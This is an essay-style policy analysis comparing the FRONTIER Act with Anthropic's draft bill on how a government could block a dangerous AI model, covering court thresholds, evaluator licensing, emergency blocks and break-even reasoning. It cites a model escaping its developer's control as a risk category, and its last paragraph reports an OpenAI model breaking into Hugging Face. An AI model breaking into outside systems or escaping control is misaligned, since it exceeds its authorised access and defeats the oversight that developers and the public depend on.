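In December 2011 the Japanese government set conditions for ending the Fukushima evacuation orders. The expected radiation dose had to be no more than 20 millisieverts a year, basic services had to be working again, and officials had to consult residents. The first district reopened in April 2014, and most areas outside the worst-contaminated zone had reopened by 2017. Many residents thought the dose limit was too high, but they at least knew the conditions for lifting the orders. The American scientists whose tuberculosis grants stopped in 2025 were given no such conditions for restoring them.

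The FRONTIER Act follows the better example. Each order would have to state the conditions for lifting it, and the secretary would have to lift it once the developer met them or the risk had passed. Officials would have 14 days to answer a request to lift an order. Any extension of Amodei's waiting period needs similar conditions. A law could require the agency granting an extension to name the unfinished tests and to end the extension when evaluators complete them.

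### When the government wants to block a model

Most of the limits in Anthropic's draft bill apply before the government can impose a block. The government would have to show a federal court a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The FRONTIER Act uses a similar threshold for damage but a very different procedure.

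| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who can block a model | The commerce secretary | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request |
| How the court treats the government's view | Overturns a final order only if it is arbitrary or unlawful | Decides every question for itself |
| Harm done by the block | The secretary need not estimate it | The court must consider it |
| Outside evaluators | Need a licence | Need only register |

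In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that the draft bill might make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is today, partly because it would prevent state courts and legislatures from suspending it. Charlie Bullock of LawAI adds that unlicensed evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse, but that the bar for using it must not be so high that nobody does. He compared the procedure to emergency rules on workplace safety and promised to revise the wording on state laws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes this reply and answers that AI mistakes may be impossible to undo, so the government should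 block first and argue later. He points out that the workplace law lets a court halt dangerous work without notice. Such an order lasts at most five days, which limits the harm if it is a mistake.

Break-even analysis supports blocking a model briefly on weak evidence, but for longer only on strong evidence. Suppose a model provides benefits worth $1 billion a month, and the feared disaster would kill 10,000 people. At $10 million per life, the benefits lost in a five-day block are worth as much as preventing 17 deaths, so the block is worthwhile if it has more than a 0.17% chance of preventing the disaster. A 45-day block needs a 1.5% chance and a 90-day block 3%. The FRONTIER Act roughly follows this pattern, since it requires only a preliminary judgement at first and a full written finding later, but 45 days is a long time to wait for the finding. Anthropic's draft requires a detailed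 case at the outset, when the government is likely to know least.

The critics therefore seem right about speed and evaluators, but they are less convincing about the duty to consider the harm of blocking a model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objects that Anthropic's draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. A court would already have to find an imminent catastrophic risk, so it could hardly overlook that harm, though the law should list both harms. German officials in 2011 had no duty to count the deaths from replacing nuclear reactors with coal, and did not do so. Anthropic's draft is better than the FRONTIER Act on this point.

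### Slow limits and public support

A careless developer can exploit every limit on a safety rule. A company can use a hearing to gain time, train just below a threshold or describe a product as medical. Delay matters more for AI than for reactors, because once someone has copied a model's files, no order can bring them back. This is a good reason to allow a short emergency block before the limits apply, but not to leave the limits out.

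Supporters of limits argue that measures without them lose public support. India's forced sterilisations helped to bring down the government and damaged voluntary family planning for years. But people sometimes tolerate unlimited precautions for a long time. From 2006 to 2025, most American air passengers had to take off their shoes at security because of one failed bombing in 2001, under a rule with no expiry date. People seem to tolerate a small burden shared by everyone more readily than a large one that falls on a few. A broad block on AI models would be a large burden for the researchers and companies that rely on them.

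Without a law, the government may also act with no limits, as the Trump administration did when it briefly banned exports of Anthropic's Fable 5. Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* argues that official statements before the model's release had suggested Anthropic was free to go ahead. Mowshowitz, who supports strong powers to block models, thinks the improvised ban did lasting damage to relations with allies and to trust in American technology. The FRONTIER Act would make its own procedure the only legal way to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk.

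Limits are easier to agree on before a disaster than after one. Congress passed the Patriot Act about six weeks after the September 2001 attacks. AI incidents are already creating similar pressure to legislate. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that after an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, Representative Suhas Subramanyam pushed to add rules on containing AI models to the FRONTIER Act and to have a committee take up the bill in September.
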